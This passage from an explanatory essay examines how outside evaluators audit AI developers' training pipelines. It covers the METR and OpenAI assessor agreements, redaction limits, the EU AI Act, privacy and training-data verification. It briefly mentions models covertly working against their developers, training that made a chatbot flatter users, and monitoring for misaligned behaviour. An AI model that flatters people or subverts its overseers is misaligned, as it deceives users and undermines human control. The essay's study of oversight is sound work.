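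Anthropic then promised broader access. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting embedded evaluators help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

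The commitment is broad enough to cover reward signals and environments, but METR's report of 5 November was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the work behind it would not have revealed a faulty reward. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage.

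In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what they have to take on trust.

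Similar redactions could do more damage in a report on a training error. After Anthropic's errors became public, OpenAI found that its own graders had read models' reasoning. If Anthropic had disclosed only that a technical fault affected some training, other developers would not have known what to look for.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Assessors can receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on what an evaluation needs.

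| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Material from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether training encourages it | Checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records |
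| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing model internals | Model internals |

Apollo Research's assessment, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), comes closest to a pipeline audit. It involves a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and the first of its four topics is whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. METR's sample of training episodes could reveal behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. But METR would also need the exact input to the scoring code to find an error like the one that exposed Claude's reasoning, and the terms for its assessment don't mention that input.

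None of the four assessments is mainly about user ratings or preference data. If training on thumbs-up ratings were again making ChatGPT flatter people, Transluce might find that OpenAI's sycophancy tests were weak, but nobody in the programme has the specific job of checking what the ratings measure.

OpenAI also kept more control than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access during the six weeks. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused.

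Publication has several limits too:

- OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
- Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.
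- OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

The restriction on internal models could hide useful evidence about training. The Russian replies came from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, so an outside evaluator under a similar rule might not have been able to report them. Delaying publication to allow time for a fix is easier to defend, because publishing a security flaw while it still works helps attackers. That reason applies less to a bad label or a goblin reward, which outsiders can't exploit.

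Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

More outside evaluators may follow. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, which signed it, is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations. But in September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. Whether they examine rewards and training data will therefore depend largely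 on what each company agrees to.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on paper than any of these agreements. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent, and to examine the data for possible biases. If a similar duty had applied to the hospital algorithm, its developer would have had to state the assumption that spending represented need for care, and a reviewer could have challenged it without inspecting the model.

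The Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from and how it was labelled. Authorities can demand this documentation, and the training data if they need it, but the public has no general right to either. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

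Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for the summary covers broad sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites and data from users. A summary could therefore show that a company trains on users' data, but not how much weight a thumbs-up has in the reward.

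Other laws require narrower audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. As Cen and Alur explain, that audit must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor may examine other features of the tool but doesn't have to.

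Selection rates can be badly misleading when the label is wrong. New York's law does not cover hospitals, but a comparison of selection rates would have made the hospital algorithm appear to favor Black patients, because it automatically selected them about 1.5 times as often as white patients.

### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies have serious reasons to limit access to training records. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Some laws explicitly protect such secrets. California's privacy act, for example, does not require businesses to divulge them in its risk assessments.

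Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking the secrets away. A developer can let auditors run analyses through a controlled interface that doesn't release the weights, or in a secure room at its offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works similarly, sending more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Contracts can bind auditors to confidentiality, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

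Interfaces need careful design because some harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an accidentally exposed access point in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents are a good reason to keep the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, as the OpenAI pilot does.

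### The privacy of raters and users

Preference data and chat logs include details about people's opinions, illnesses and quarrels. Removing names helps protect their privacy, but a label audit may need the personal details that a company would most like to delete. In the earlier example of college advice, an auditor can't discover that the reward model fails low-income students without knowing which raters have low incomes.

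Casper and colleagues describe one solution, in which the company gives the auditor an invented dataset with the same structure as the real one. The auditor writes and tests the analysis on the invented data, and the company runs it on the real data. The auditor could then learn, without reading anyone's record, what share of low-income raters preferred the answer about Pell Grants.

Results about very small groups can still identify people. A company might refuse to report on any group with fewer than, say, 50 raters, but then the audit could miss harm to a small minority. Asking some raters for permission to share their records with auditors would reduce the problem, though raters who agree may differ from those who don't.

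### Cost and independence

Outside audits need scarce experts. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks of work, and Apollo Research's pilot will take about 24 person-months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation.

Open-ended searches for unknown faults make audits laborious. A check for one known fault can take much less work. Redwood Research, for example, estimated that detecting exposed reasoning would take a couple of person-weeks. The hospital chart takes even less once somebody has the scores and the health records.

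Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, however large its budget. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which would often disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. METR refuses payment, which partly addresses this objection, and its right to disclose redactions helps a little more. But METR still can't demand records that Anthropic prefers to withhold, and only a law or a regulator could give it that power.

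Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised safety claims that somebody could verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra is surely right about that broad question. But whether the reward code received the chain of thought is a factual question that an auditor can settle by reading the code's inputs. Audits of labels and pipelines could start with claims of this sort.

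### Checking the paperwork

Auditors who receive only documents may end up checking only that the documents exist. Better documentation helps somewhat. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes that every dataset come with written answers about why people created it, how they collected and labelled it, and what it should not be used for. A datasheet for the hospital's data could have warned that bills reflect access to care, but only if its writer knew this and chose to mention it. A datasheet is therefore most useful to an auditor who can compare it with the data.

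A dishonest or careless developer might also hand over a dataset that differs from the one it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which studies how a developer could prove what a model learned from. In outline, such a check can work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that will determine the order of the data, so it can't choose them afterwards to fit a false story.
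2. During training, it saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the declared recent data unusually well, since models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen.
4. The verifier can also repeat a few stretches of training from the saved checkpoints and compare the resulting weights.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 equal stretches and the developer lied about 10% of them. Repeating 30 randomly chosen stretches takes about 3% of the original computation and has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one that the developer lied about. The verifier must allow for small differences between runs, because the same calculation can give slightly different weights on different hardware.

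Reinforcement learning is harder to verify this way because the model produces its own training examples, so the verifier needs the environments, the scoring code and any reward models as well as the data. A successful check shows only that the records are genuine. For the hospital algorithm, it would have confirmed that the developer trained on patients' bills, but the auditor would still have had to ask whether bills were the right thing to predict.
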